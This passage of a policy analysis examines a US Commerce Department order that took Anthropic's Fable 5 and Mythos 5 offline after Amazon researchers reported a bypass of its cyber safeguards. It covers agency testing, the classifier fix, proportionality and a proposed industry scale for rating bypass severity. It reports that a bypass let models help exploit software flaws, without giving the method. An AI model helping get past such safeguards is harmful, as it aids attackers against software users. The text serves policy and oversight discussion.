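Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day.

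Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else a bypass might get from a model with Mythos's abilities. Anthropic's tests do not fully resolve that concern, because they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a variation on their method might have obtained more. But Anthropic said nobody had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests, and no official has publicly described one.

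Besides the bypass, suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been a reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that Anthropic had expanded an approved list of 111 organizations with access by adding about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Anthropic says that it cut off the company's access when the government asked, and that officials did not mention Chinese access during the talks about the bypass.

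### What the testers knew

Anthropic says US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Amazon reported its bypass to the government within about two days of the launch. The earlier testers had either missed it or thought it unimportant, so their results would have been of limited help on June 12, whichever agency decided.

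Before the order, the White House checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, and officials felt they had "proof," POLITICO reported. But the NSA was not neutral. According to the *Post*, it had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Nobody seems to have asked an agency without a position on the matter to check the evidence.

The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is less clear. In July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the bureau had done its own analysis. According to S&P Global (2026), he replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. His answer does not make clear whether CAISI examined the bypass before the letter or only afterward. Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

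The testers had much more influence over the restart. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. According to a US official, CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. Several agency heads then approved the result one by one. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

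Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is less clear why the models had to go offline, although safeguards can be strong in general and still have a flaw that needs fixing.

### Speed and accuracy

The government took the models offline a little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's robotaxis. No agency had to wait for another to decide, because the Commerce Department did not need another department's signature and President Trump had directed Lutnick to act. Jassy could pass on the information quickly only because he could reach the Treasury Secretary. A graduate student who found the same bypass might have spent weeks looking for an official who would listen.

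On the public evidence, the order was probably a wrongful stop. A shutdown prevents only the harm that attackers could not have done with another model. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the harm with other models, the earlier calculation's threshold for a full stop would rise from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Anthropic told officials on June 12 that other models could do the same things, and the officials could have checked this by giving GPT-5.5 the same task. Classified evidence, particularly about China, could change this assessment.

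The order led to a repair, but a firm commitment from Anthropic to make that repair might have been enough to avoid a shutdown. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

### Proportion

Anthropic's classifiers could already send a blocked Fable 5 request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Officials could have asked the company to send every request about software security there until it fixed the hole. Programmers would have had worse help for a few weeks, while people using Fable 5 for other work would have noticed little. Export control law did not stop officials from negotiating such a limit, but the power in Lutnick's letter restricted access by nationality rather than by capability.

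The bypass is an even weaker reason for taking Mythos 5 offline, because its users were vetted partners who already had access to its hacking abilities and so had little reason to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The suspicion about Chinese access would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, but not why he withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The two models may have needed separate orders with separate reasons.

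The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, which Rozenshtein warned could exclude some of the researchers needed to solve the problem. Lutnick restored their access to Mythos 5 two weeks later. The ban on foreign employees may therefore have prolonged the shutdown.

### Reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but he did not explain what was wrong with the models. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had to guess what to repair, and other developers could not tell whether their own models had the same problem.

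On June 18, four members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same capability, and which official would decide when the public could use it again. Two of the signers, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, have backed rival proposals for regulating frontier models. Lawmakers with such different plans had to ask the same basic questions six days after the order, so the department has not explained itself well enough.

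Secrecy makes sense when the bureau tells a chipmaker to stop supplying one Chinese customer, because a public notice would warn that customer. There is much less reason for it with a service that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people use, since they notice immediately when it disappears. Officials could have kept the bypass secret while publishing what kind of danger they had found and what a fix had to achieve.

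### The terms of the restart

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks," the chance that the model would reach the wrong users, and found suitable safeguards in place. He let organizations on an attached list use the model and reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 had to wait, although it had more safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, because they could check a list of American organizations more easily than the whole public.

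On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department could restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether the company had broken them.

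Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to the testers, and provide computing power for joint research. The company had already been giving officials some early access, so the order did not produce all of this cooperation. But Anthropic made these promises while its best models were offline, which limited its freedom to refuse.

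The restart resembles a rule under which one agency can stop a model but the agencies that reviewed it must agree to its return. The reviewers did useful work, since they sent back the first repair. But they had no published test or deadline, and Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy them or how many agency heads had to agree.

### A power borrowed from export law

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as warehouses of goods with serial numbers. The events of June 12 suggest otherwise for hosted models. Anthropic's control over its own servers gave the government an effective chokepoint, which it used in one evening without a law written for AI. The paper's argument is much stronger for open-weight models. The department could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws, and the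 department's rules exempt software that the developer has already published.

The order also worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a long fight with the government could have endangered the company's planned share sale. A developer with less to lose might have kept serving users and asked a judge to rule that remote access is not an export. If the judge agreed, the government could lose its fastest way to stop a frontier model during a real emergency. Congress could remove that risk by creating a legal power specifically for suspending deployed models.

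The episode is weaker evidence about whether the agency that tests models should also have the power to suspend them. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, and the White House directed everyone involved, so authority was less divided than the number of agencies suggests. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this mattered, but one case cannot separate the effects of a hasty procedure from those of a bad relationship. An agency with full test results and the same grievances might have issued the same order.

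In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, the public might not hear about a second one unless a popular service disappeared or the company disclosed it. If a developer received a letter and delayed a release without saying why, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the model was simply not ready.

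### A scale for the next bypass

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for rating the severity of a bypass, which could give officials a clearer basis for a future order. The scale has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

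On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher for ease of use, since Anthropic described the method as relatively simple. The draft in Anthropic's June announcement did not specify how to combine the scores, and no score would oblige the government to act or to hold back. If the department adopted the scale, it would still have to decide which scores justify a warning, a restriction or a shutdown. It should also have someone other than the companies do the scoring, because each company would be rating either its own model or a rival's.
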